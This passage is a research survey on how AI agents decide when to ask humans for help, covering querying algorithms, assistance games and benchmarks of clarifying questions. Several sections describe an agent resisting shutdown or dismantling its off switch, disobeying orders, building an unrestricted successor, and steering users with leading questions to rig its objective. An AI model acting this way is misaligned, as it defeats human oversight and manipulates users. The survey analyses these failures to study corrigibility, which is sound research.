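Whether the assumption holds depends on how the distance is measured. By file name, "contract_draft" and "contract_signed" are close together, but a suitable measure would put them far apart because deleting the second could do far more harm. The agent needs to know how far the current situation is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about, though it doesn't need to know L or understand the measure. In their 2025 work, Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

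Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which the 2024 paper proves is impossible even when the mentor follows a fairly simple rule.

### Why similarity isn't enough

Local generalization alone doesn't guarantee safety. Theorem 4.1 in the 2024 paper shows that if the share of steps on which an agent asks questions falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. The agent may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

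The proof represents each situation as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose this range is split into 100,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other has a risk of at most 1 in 200,000. The safe action varies at random between sections, so an answer about one section doesn't help the agent choose in the others.

An agent that asks 10,000 questions over 10 million steps gets information about at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, and half of its guesses are wrong. A wrong guess has an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 400,000, which satisfies local generalization with L equal to 1. Yet the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the steps.

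### When both harm and questions can fall to zero

The agent fails in this example because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern for the agent to learn. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn.

One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations to which the class can assign every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "delete files older than a certain age" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule keeps the older of two files and deletes the newer one. A finite VC dimension is enough if nature or an opponent can choose only a probability distribution over situations, and that distribution can't concentrate too heavily on any small region.

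If an opponent can choose each situation exactly, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which limits how many mistakes the opponent can force. The age rules do not have one, because the opponent can keep presenting files whose ages lie between those the mentor is known to keep and those the mentor is known to delete, and make the agent wrong every time.

The algorithm combines two kinds of question. The agent keeps a weight for each rule the mentor might be following. At random moments, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of rules that don't match the answer. Otherwise, it uses the weights to choose an action and checks whether the mentor has taken the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. If not, it asks. The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits the risk from each one.

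### Doing the job as well as avoiding disaster

An agent can avoid catastrophe by never clearing a folder, but that doesn't make it useful. In 2024 Plaut and his co-authors left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an environment with irreversible actions and no second attempt. Their 2025 work shows that it can, under the same conditions on the mentor's rule and the situations.

This result uses a stricter measure of regret than some earlier work. Some researchers compare the agent with a better policy only from the position the agent has already reached. An agent that has chosen low reward forever then looks perfect, because nothing it does afterwards matters. Plaut and colleagues instead let the mentor and the agent start from the same place and follow their own paths. They split the difference in reward into two parts:

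- **Worse positions:** what the mentor earns on their own path, minus what the mentor's actions would earn in the positions the agent reaches.
- **Worse actions:** what the mentor's actions would earn in those positions, minus what the agent earns there.

If the agent deletes a contract on Monday, the first part includes the loss on Tuesday, when even the mentor can no longer find the contract. The proof shows that total regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on the agent's added risk of catastrophe. If that bound approaches zero as T grows, so does the average regret per step.

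The agent ignores rewards and learns only from the mentor, so the theorem guarantees only that its results will be close to the mentor's. If the mentor archives every folder, the agent learns to do the same.

The number of questions is a more immediate problem. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of steps where the agent asks a question falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table sets all constants to 1, so it shows only how the bound changes with n.

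| Numbers describing a situation, n | Share of questions in a job of a million steps | Length of job at which the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 steps |
| 3 | 18% | 10^16 steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 steps |

The agent may need an earlier answer from a situation close to each one it could meet, and the number of answers this takes grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

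In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain from acting. The agent starts with a policy that works in familiar situations. It can keep its average regret low if situations come independently from one fixed distribution, but not if every situation is far from anything familiar, because then it has no safe way to explore.

### Expecting the worst from anything new

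An agent can also be cautious without measuring similarity. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that assigns probabilities to many *world-models*, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from the agent's actions. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models.

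Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.95 to a world-model in which the files in the folder are unwanted, and the rest to one in which they are needed. If β is 0.90, the agent considers only the first model and deletes the files, but if β is 0.99, it considers both and archives them.

To decide when to hand over to the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It then calculates how much the mentor would earn if both models were correct. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also takes over if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of handing over approaches zero.

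The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Suppose E is such an event, for example the deletion of a signed contract. If a program can recognise E quickly enough, the agent's list includes a world-model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The agent can't distinguish the two models using anything it observes before E. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the pessimistic model, so every plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or hands over, even if nobody has told it that E is bad or described E to it.

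The chance that the agent causes E before the mentor does is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the probability that the agent first gave to the true world-model and c is the probability of the pessimistic model relative to that of the true one. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, β must be above 0.9999999 to keep this bound below 1 percent. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent could begin after the mentor has led the work for a long time, which would raise the probability of the true model.

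Unlike Plaut and colleagues' agent, this one can improve on its mentor. If the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half of the time. But the method is far too slow to compute in any complex environment, and the performance result doesn't cover how long learning takes. The result also compares the agent with the mentor only from the position the agent has reached, so the protection against irreversible harm comes entirely from the safety theorem.

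### A simpler rule for handing over

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect by widening the range of rewards the agent thinks possible. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also believes it might receive −L, a large loss. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands over to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below.

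If p is the probability that rewards will fall permanently to −L, the expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1) × p. With L at 999, a probability of 0.002 is enough to make the agent hand over to a mentor. The agent also lets the mentor take over at random, less and less often, so that it can learn from them.

The safety theorem depends on how simple an event is to describe. Let K be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that recognises the event. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent never causes the event before a mentor has. For the guarantee to cover an event that takes 20 more bits to describe, L must be about a million times larger. The bound on the expected number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L.

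Ebtekar and Cohen improve on the 2020 result by showing how quickly the agent catches up with its best mentor. The number of steps on which it falls noticeably short grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3). But this bound contains a factor of about L². With L at 999, the bound is uninformative until the job is longer than 10^20 steps, and that value of L covers only events with K + C below ten bits. The agent may do much better than the bound, but nobody has tested this experimentally, and the exact agent cannot be computed.

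The theorem also rules out good events that have never happened before, such as a better way of organising the files that no mentor has tried. It assumes, too, that mentors stay safe even when they take over in a situation the agent has created. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

### Asking which features of the world may change

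A user can also permit particular changes. Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh developed this approach in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018) and *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints in Markov Decision Processes* (2020). They describe the world as a list of features. The agent knows that it may change some of them and must not change others, and it leaves the rest unchanged unless the user permits otherwise. The user therefore decides which changes are acceptable, whereas side-effect penalties discourage changes in general.

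Suppose the agent may empty the folder but doesn't know whether it may change three other features: the contents of the archive, the existence of the files, and the backups. It has three plans.

| Plan | Permission needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Archive the files | Archive | 6 |
| Delete the files | Files | 10 |
| Delete the files and their backups | Files and backups | 11 |

At first the agent has no plan that it knows to be safe. In the 2020 paper, which covers this case, the agent tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. Suppose the user would allow changes to the archive with probability 0.98 and deletion of the files with probability 0.95, and either permission would give the agent a safe plan. If the agent asks about the archive first, it needs a second question only when she says no, so it asks 1.02 questions on average. If it asks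 about the files first, the average is 1.05. If she forbids both, no safe plan exists, and the agent doesn't need to ask about the backups.

Once she has allowed archiving, the agent has a safe plan worth 6 and can look for a better one. In the 2018 paper, the agent chooses its questions at this stage by minimax regret. Without another question, it could miss a plan worth 11, so its largest possible regret is 5. Asking only about the backups doesn't help, because the agent still couldn't delete the files. Asking about the files reduces the largest regret to 1. If she says yes, the agent can delete the files for 10 and misses at most the extra 1 for the backups. If she says no, archiving is the best plan available.

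Running the two methods one after the other can waste a question. The agent asks about the archive and then about the files before it can delete anything. If it had asked about the files first, then 95 percent of the time it would have needed only that question to get permission for the better plan.

This approach gives a firm guarantee without a measure of similarity or a list of world-models. The agent won't delete the files without permission, however confident it is that the user doesn't want them. But the guarantee holds only if the list of features is complete, the agent correctly predicts what each plan will change, and the user's answers are right.

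### Asking when more than one action is plausible

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, an early method for deciding when a robot that plans with a language model should ask for help. The model generates several possible actions and gives each a confidence score. The robot keeps the actions that score above a cut-off and asks for help if more than one remains. KnowNo sets the cut-off using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that works even if the model's confidence scores are poor estimates of probability.

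For the folder, suppose the agent has 99 earlier cases in which someone has recorded the right action. It chooses a cut-off, say 0.15, that the right action's confidence score reaches in 95 of them. If the agent then gives deletion a score of 0.80 and archiving 0.20, it asks, because both scores reach the cut-off. If the scores are 0.95 and 0.05, only deletion reaches it, so the agent deletes the files.

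If the new case comes from the same source as the earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the cases are ranked by score. The right action therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of staying on the list. If the person picks correctly when asked, the agent succeeds at least 95 percent of the time.

This guarantee no longer holds if the kinds of cases change. If the 99 folders held only temporary files, they are weak evidence of how often the agent will be right about folders of contracts. The guarantee also counts every failure the same, whether the agent keeps some rubbish or destroys a contract. And a 95 percent success rate per job is weak protection over many jobs, since ten independent jobs would all succeed only about 60 percent of the time.

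Later work has mostly improved the scores rather than removed these limits. *Introspective Planning* (2024), by Kaiqu Liang, Zixu Zhang and Jaime Fernández Fisac, gives the language model examples of reasoning about ambiguous instructions before it scores the actions. Combining this with conformal prediction reduced unnecessary questions at the same guaranteed success rate.

### What researchers can prove about assistance games

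In an assistance game, the person's own actions can serve as answers. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with T rounds, in which the objective can change between rounds. In each round, the person acts first and the assistant responds. The assistant sees the reward but not what another response would have earned.

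The person and the assistant have to learn what the person's actions mean while they are earning rewards. With ten objectives and five actions for each player, there are 5^15, or about 30 billion, possible joint policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found an efficient method by showing that each extra pairing of a person's action with a response adds less when the assistant already has many. The person's algorithm rarely changes its plan, and the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly when it does.

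Together, the algorithms are guaranteed to earn about 63 percent (exactly 1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies, minus a shortfall. Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average per round approaches zero. If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing new plans, the shortfall grows only as about T^(1/2). No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction with a similarly small shortfall, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

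If the best pair of policies would earn 0.9 per round, the guarantee approaches only 0.57. It holds only if the person follows a particular algorithm, which real users won't do, and the sequence of objectives is fixed before the game starts. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning faces fundamental limits if the objectives can depend on earlier rounds.

The result also doesn't cover irreversible harm. Every round offers the same actions and rewards as the one before, apart from the change in objective, so a contract deleted in round 3 would be back in the folder for round 4.

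## What if the answers are wrong, or the agent can sway them?

A question about the folder is worth 2.6 only if the user always answers correctly. Suppose she is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not she needs the files. The agent still does best to delete the files if she says "not needed" and archive them if she says "needed". Each cell below is the chance of a case multiplied by its reward.

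| | She says "not needed", agent deletes | She says "needed", agent archives |
|---|---|---|
| Files unwanted | 0.855 × 10 | 0.095 × 6 |
| Files needed | 0.005 × (−50) | 0.045 × 2 |

The total is 8.96, so the question is worth 1.96. Each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.064 to that value. If she is right 75 percent of the time, the question is worth 1.0, which barely justifies her usual effort. If she is right less than about 59 percent of the time, the agent should ignore her answer.

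The value of a question also depends on which answers are wrong. Suppose she always recognises rubbish but has forgotten half of the files she needs. She is then right 97.5 percent of the time, but the question is worth only 1.3 because her mistakes are the kind that lose 52.

### How people make mistakes

As *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) notes, most work on learning from people models human error much as the off-switch game did, with fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For a choice between options A and B, the formula is:

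chance of choosing A = exp(β × value of A) / [exp(β × value of A) + exp(β × value of B)]

Here a larger β means a more reliable person, the opposite of its meaning in that game. At β = 0 she chooses at random. If β is 0.55, the folder's user would keep unwanted files 10 percent of the time and almost never give up files she needs. The question would then be worth 2.22.

This is too optimistic about a user who has forgotten a contract, because she doesn't know what is at stake. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person can follow the formula exactly only if she estimates every option's value perfectly.

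An agent also has to choose a value for β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in simulated grid maps that setting β too high, which means trusting people too much, did more harm than setting it too low. Their explanation is that when a person makes a mistake, the probability of her choice under her true objective falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If she makes no mistakes, her true objective remains among the best explanations of her choices whatever β the agent assumes.

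That argument starts from a belief that treats all objectives as equally likely. This matters because trusting the user too little is safe only when the agent's default action is safe. In the folder example, if the agent starts with a 0.50 probability that the files are not needed, and the user, who is right 90 percent of the time, says "not needed", the probability should rise to 0.90, which is still too low for deletion. An agent that thinks she is right 99 percent of the time deletes the files and loses 1.6 on average, while one that trusts her too little archives them and loses nothing. But if the agent starts at 0.95 and thinks she is right only 55 percent of the time, it deletes the files even after she says she needs them, and so loses the whole 1.96 that asking was worth.

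Ghosal and colleagues recommend measuring people's reliability instead of guessing it. They gave people practice objectives, so that the right responses were known, and fitted β to the results. In simulation, using four practice objectives with five responses each did almost as well as knowing the true β. The fitted value also affects which kind of feedback to ask for, because demonstrations were more informative than choices between two options when people were reliable, but less informative when they were unreliable.

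A single β still treats errors as random noise. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary it from answer to answer. They train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses, and use another language model to estimate the probability D that a known bias influenced each choice. They then set:

β = 1 / [1 + exp(−k × (t − D))]

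The designer chooses the threshold t and the steepness k. An answer that probably reflects a bias gets a β near 0 and has little effect on training. In tests where the biased response was marked as preferred three times out of four, models trained this way chose the unbiased response more often than models trained normally.

Those biased choices were simulated, and the test questions had known right answers, but nobody has a known answer to check against when a user says whether she needs her files. If a judge treated every unexpected answer as probably biased, it would discount the answers that matter most, because the agent changes what it does only when the user unexpectedly says she needs the files.

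### When to depart from an order

If people make mistakes, an agent can sometimes serve them better by disobeying. For example, if a user has kept every signed contract in fifty folders and then orders the agent to delete one, the order is probably a mistake. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order at every step and may follow it or do something else. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a file's age and size, and the robot learns the weights from the orders. They prove that a robot with a correct model earns at least as much reward on average as one that always obeys, and that the two act alike only if the person never makes a mistake.

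The robot eventually gains more by disobeying an error-prone person, but it takes longer to learn what she wants. It obeys less as it learns, until it follows only her correct orders.

This changes when the robot's model leaves out some of the features that matter to the user. In simulations, such robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. For example, if the user cares whether a file is signed but the agent tracks only age and size, her orders look erratic, so the agent treats them as mistakes and overrides them. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

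Milli and colleagues therefore suggest giving the robot's model too many features rather than too few, and testing the model during a trial period. The robot could obey the first ten orders, for example, and check whether it would have followed each one if it had come first. A robot that acts on the best-fitting weights should nearly always find that it would have, because it follows any first order that some set of weights could justify. If it often finds that it would not have, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should keep obeying.

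The advice to err on the side of obedience comes from a model in which every step starts afresh, so no order does lasting damage. But if a user mistakenly orders an agent to delete a contract, the loss could be permanent. The agent can instead archive the file and ask her to confirm, which keeps the mistake reversible without overriding her.

### An agent that no answer can correct

Milli and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the agent draws the right conclusions from what it observes. Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how a single programming error can break the guarantee.

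In his example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and only she knows which. A safe action is worth 1. One agent in ten has a sign error and scores the risky action at 2 or 54. Both scores are above 1, so the faulty agent takes the risky action whatever she tells it. Five percent of the time, a faulty agent takes the risky action when it is worth −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since nothing in the game is worth more than 2, she can't bring the average above zero, however she gives orders.

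An off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it, because shutdown scores 0 and the faulty agent expects at least 2. Similarly, a folder agent that scored a lost file at +50 would delete the files after any answer, so it would value every question at zero and never ask one.

If the designer hard-codes the agent to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and switch off any agent that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty agent will avoid the places where the switch works if it can. Carey considers rewarding the agent for shutting down. A large reward makes agents that work properly switch themselves off too. A reward equal to what the agent would otherwise have received removes its reason to resist being switched off, but the agent will then dismantle the switch for a slight benefit, such as reusing its parts.

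The trial period can also miss an error. Suppose the agent's records list both archiving and deleting as "cleared". The agent correctly predicts the user's choice for ten folders in which she archived everything, passes the test and then deletes the eleventh.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify and that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the agent separate reward functions for safety and for the task, and ranks safety first, so no amount of task reward can outweigh it. Both proposals protect the person's ability to correct the agent without relying on the agent's uncertainty about what she wants.

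### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that doubt may not keep an agent correctable even when its code has no errors. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument, which *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes as MIRI's response to the Berkeley centre led by Stuart Russell. It runs as follows:

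1. The agent is unsure which of several objectives is right, and no single outcome does well under all of them.
2. The agent believes that people act on the right objective, so their behaviour is evidence about it.
3. If people reach for the off switch, the agent infers that it is pursuing the wrong objective. If it could otherwise only guess or compromise, it does best to shut down and leave the work to them.
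4. The agent can also avoid shutdown, learn all it can from watching people, and then act on what it has learned.
5. If the agent is more capable than people, this plan scores higher than shutting down.
6. Once the agent can learn nothing more, it averages over any doubt that remains and acts as if it had one fixed objective.
7. An agent that foresees all this has a reason to resist shutdown now.

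Suppose a compromise between the remaining objectives is worth 4, people working alone would achieve 6, and an agent that knew the right objective would achieve 10. Without the plan in step 4, the agent shuts down because 6 is more than 4, but with the plan it resists shutdown because 10 is more than 6.

Blocking step 4 by making the agent believe that it can't learn the right objective from what it sees would contradict step 2. If people's behaviour carries no information about the objective, the agent has no reason to defer to them.

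Defenders of assistance games reply that resisting shutdown does no harm if the agent ends up with the right objective, since shutdown would then leave people worse off. Arbital agrees, but objects that nobody knows how to write a starting belief that reliably leads to the right objective. So the dispute is about whether the agent's list of objectives and its model of people are good enough, which is also Carey's concern. But the defenders' reply doesn't restore the safeguard, because people want an off switch for the cases where the agent's belief is wrong.

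Another reply is that full updating may be a long way off. A user's needs change from week to week, so a folder agent may never run out of things to learn, and its designers can improve its model in the meantime. This reply supports uncertainty as a temporary protection, but it is weaker against step 7, because an agent that plans far ahead can act on what it expects to learn.

Some defenders also say that the critics want an impossible agent, one that learns from evidence but never concludes that the person correcting it is mistaken. If such an agent is impossible, deference has to be based on something other than uncertainty, as Carey proposed. The critics' objection shows that uncertainty isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't rule out using uncertainty alongside other protections.

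### Choosing a question for its answer

The agent can also influence the user's answers. Armstrong (2015) observed in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent that learns its values is in effect selecting the values it will have.

Suppose a designer scores the folder agent by whichever objective the user endorses. If the agent asks a neutral question, it scores 9.6 on average. If it asks, "Shall I get rid of this old clutter for you?" and the user always agrees, it scores 10 every time, even though the true value of deleting every folder is only 7.0. The agent prefers the leading question because "not needed" is the easier objective to satisfy.

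Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that a learning process should have:

- **Unriggable:** the reward function that the agent can expect to learn, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever policy it follows.
- **Uninfluenceable:** facts about the world fix the probability of each reward function, and the agent's experience serves only as evidence about those facts.

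In symbols, a process is uninfluenceable if:

P(R | history) = sum over possible worlds μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

The agent's actions affect the history, and so how much it learns, but not P(R | μ).

Their main example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its objective. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it chooses its own objective by choosing whom to ask. If asking the mother carried a penalty of 1, the child would still ask her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. Yet asking the father would be better by 1 under either objective.

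Armstrong and colleagues then trained agents on a small map with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. An agent loses 0.1 reward with each step. One agent gives each career a probability of one half until it hears an answer, then adopts the first one it hears. The other assumes the right objective is whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asks her. The true reward below is also based on the mother's answer.

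| What the parents would say | What the first agent does | Its own score | True reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

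In the top row, the agent asks a question even though it already knows the answer, because the objective takes effect only once it hears the answer. In the middle row, it avoids a question because it knows the answer and dislikes it.

The process in the last row is unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the agent asks. But it is not uninfluenceable, because the agent's choice of parent decides the objective when the parents disagree. This kind of influence can lead an agent to lose on purpose. In a chess example, a coin toss decides which colour the agent plays and therefore which side it should want to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two objectives. Each is still equally likely, but the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

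An agent that computes the value of information correctly has no reason to ask a leading question. It knows that the user would agree whether or not she needs the files, so her answer has an information value of 0. This protection depends on the agent having an accurate model of how wording affects answers.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever goal someone writes on a note an hour from now can write the note itself. If it is instead told to maximise the goal that would have been written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by forging the note. In the folder example, the designer could use the answer the user would have given to a fixed, neutral question.

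This fix leaves designers less freedom to correct the learning process later, even if they set it up badly. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to settle much of it in advance, including what counts as asking.

Many other models exclude the problem by assumption. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues fix the sequence of preferences in advance, so the assistant can't sway it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the simulated user a fixed rule for answering that depends on the conversation and what she means.

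### Preferences that form when someone asks

A user may have no settled view about an old folder until the agent asks. She says yes if it asks whether she might need the files one day, but also if it asks whether they are clutter. The two wordings play the role of the two parents, and the agent chooses her objective by how it phrases the question.

One reply is that the user does have a preference and the wording only obscures it. Horter and colleagues assume this when they try to recover what people would say without bias. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* similarly assumes that a person has a reward function but is still learning to act on it. It finds that watching her choices improve isn't generally enough to recover all of her preferences, because she also has to reveal how she ranks the worse options. If a user learns to archive every folder, her choices show that archiving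 suits her best, but not how bad deleting would be.

If there is no hidden preference, the designer can still fix a neutral wording for the question in advance. This stops the agent from steering her, though her answer will still depend partly on the wording. The agent can also archive the files until she has had time to decide. Asking today would reveal nothing, but keeping options open is still useful because the agent can learn her preference once she has formed one.

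### Values with no common scale

Some philosophers doubt that a person's values always add up to a single score. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026), a single-author preprint, draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A reward function ranks every pair of outcomes, so if Berlin is right, no reward function can represent those values completely. Asking the person more questions wouldn't help, because there are no correct weights for the agent to discover.

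Suppose the folder holds complaints about a former employee. Deleting them protects his privacy, and archiving them preserves evidence that others may need. The user may find neither option better. If she thought them equally good, a small improvement to one, such as cheaper storage for the archive, would make her prefer it. If it doesn't, scores like 10 and 6 misrepresent her preferences, and any value of information calculated from them is inaccurate too.

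The usual technical response is to keep several separate scores and discard an option only if another is better on one score and at least as good on the others. Spizzirri answers that the agent must eventually pick one of the remaining options. It can use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which he says doesn't scale.

This problem is less serious than it sounds if the agent can ask. If no weighting is correct, an arbitrary choice among the remaining options can't be wrong by that standard, though people may still care who makes it. The agent needs to ask only when such a conflict arises and the stakes justify the interruption. By answering, the user authorises a choice instead of reporting a fact, and her answer is valuable because the decision is hers to make. Spizzirri also limits his criticism of learning from people. He places the danger at the point where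 a system stops revising its account of human values, which is also where the fully updated agent stops deferring.

### When people and agents adapt to each other

*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) points out that most methods for learning preferences assume an agent can ask for feedback without affecting the task. In practice, people change what they say when they learn how an agent interprets it.

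*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that this can determine whether a person can correct a robot at all. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, and each partner will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

The person wants shape A and puts her block at the side. A literal robot assumes she acts as if working alone. Someone who wanted B would put the block at the side half of the time, so the robot raises its probability for A from b to 2b/(1 + b). When b is below 1/3, this is still below one half, and the robot puts its block on top. Putting her own block on top would have been wrong for A too, so in this case she can't get the shape she wants whatever she does.

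A *pragmatic* robot assumes that she chooses her move to inform it. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top, because that move fits only B and makes the robot's response more reliable. The robot therefore infers A from a block at the side, and it is right however small b was.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough when every objective has its own signal, signalling loses no reward, and the players are almost perfectly rational. They also argue that the pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate, but more control doesn't always mean better results. Each correct block scores 1, each wrong block scores −1, and b is 0.2.

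| Person | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses her move to inform the robot | 1.6 | **2.0** |
| Acts as if working alone | **1.6** | 1.2 |

The pragmatic robot gains 0.4 if she is signalling but loses 0.4 if she isn't, because it then mistakes a move she made without thinking of the robot for a signal. A new user may start in the bottom row and move to the top as she learns how the robot responds, so the better way to interpret her can change over time.

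Few studies follow both sides of this process. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works and found mutual adaptation in only seven. Only the AI adapted in eight, only the person adapted in twelve, and neither adapted in 23. Almost none of the works measured whether continued adaptation made the pair work better together.

The review also warns that repeated exposure to AI advice can erode the separate knowledge that made a person useful to consult. If the folder's user habitually agrees when the agent suggests deletion, her answers increasingly repeat the agent's belief. An agent that still treats them as independent evidence will become more confident without learning anything.

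## Do present AI agents ask when they should, and can they be trained to?

The methods described so far give an agent a belief about the objective and a way to estimate the value of a question. Most agents in use have neither. They are language models with an instruction, some tools and perhaps a way to message the user, and their tendency to ask questions depends largely on their training. Researchers measure this tendency by taking tasks that a model can already do, removing something from the instruction, and checking whether the model asks for it.

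### Removing part of the instruction

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 such tasks from MCP-Atlas, TheAgentCompany and SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmarks that Gulati and colleagues used to study timing. They deleted one or two details from each instruction, such as the goal or the name of a data source, and had agents attempt each altered task several times. In 121 tasks every attempt failed, so the missing information was essential. In 94 the outcome varied, and in 70 the agents reliably filled the gap themselves. A language model then played the user and answered questions only about the deleted details.

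Each cell below gives the share of runs in which the model asked a question, then its success rate without a user to ask, then its success rate with one. Success means at least one good result in three attempts.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97%; 42 → 74 | 87%; 34 → 40 | 81%; 69 → 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73%; 47 → 78 | 48%; 32 → 39 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%; 39 → 71 | 79%; 29 → 35 | 11%; 79 → 79 |
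| Gemini 3 Pro | 63%; 46 → 72 | 18%; 32 → 37 | 12%; 69 → 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%; 44 → 65 | 32%; 32 → 36 | 0%; 73 → 72 |

The same model can ask often in one kind of work and rarely in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79 percent of runs on office tasks and 11 percent of runs on software repairs. GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every run on MCP-Atlas, although agents could complete a fifth of those tasks without an answer.

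The large gains on MCP-Atlas are convincing, but the gains of four to seven points on TheAgentCompany are less so, because scores also vary by chance. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's score for partial progress on SWE-Bench Pro was 7 points higher when it had a user to ask, even though it never asked anything.

Pu and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the user was described as a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions over 300 runs, and its partial-progress score was 16.7 points higher than with nobody to ask. With no description, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When the user was described as waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 extra questions therefore added 6.6 points, while the next 80 added only 2.3. The model asked less when the user was busy, and the questions it dropped tended to be the less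 useful ones.

Vague wording can be worse than a missing detail. When Pu and colleagues replaced a file's name with a phrase like "the file", agents often confidently made a wrong assumption, but when the name was deleted entirely, they sometimes noticed the gap. An agent told to clear "the old folder" could make the same mistake if there are two old folders.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

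In LHAW, a careful reader might spot the gap before starting. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), most gaps can be found only after starting the task. The benchmark has 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries, with three to five gaps in each. One query asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races, but nothing in the database says how short a quick stop is. Other gaps are ambiguous or contradictory requirements. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 percent of the gaps when it could only read the database question, and 61 percent when it could also explore the database.

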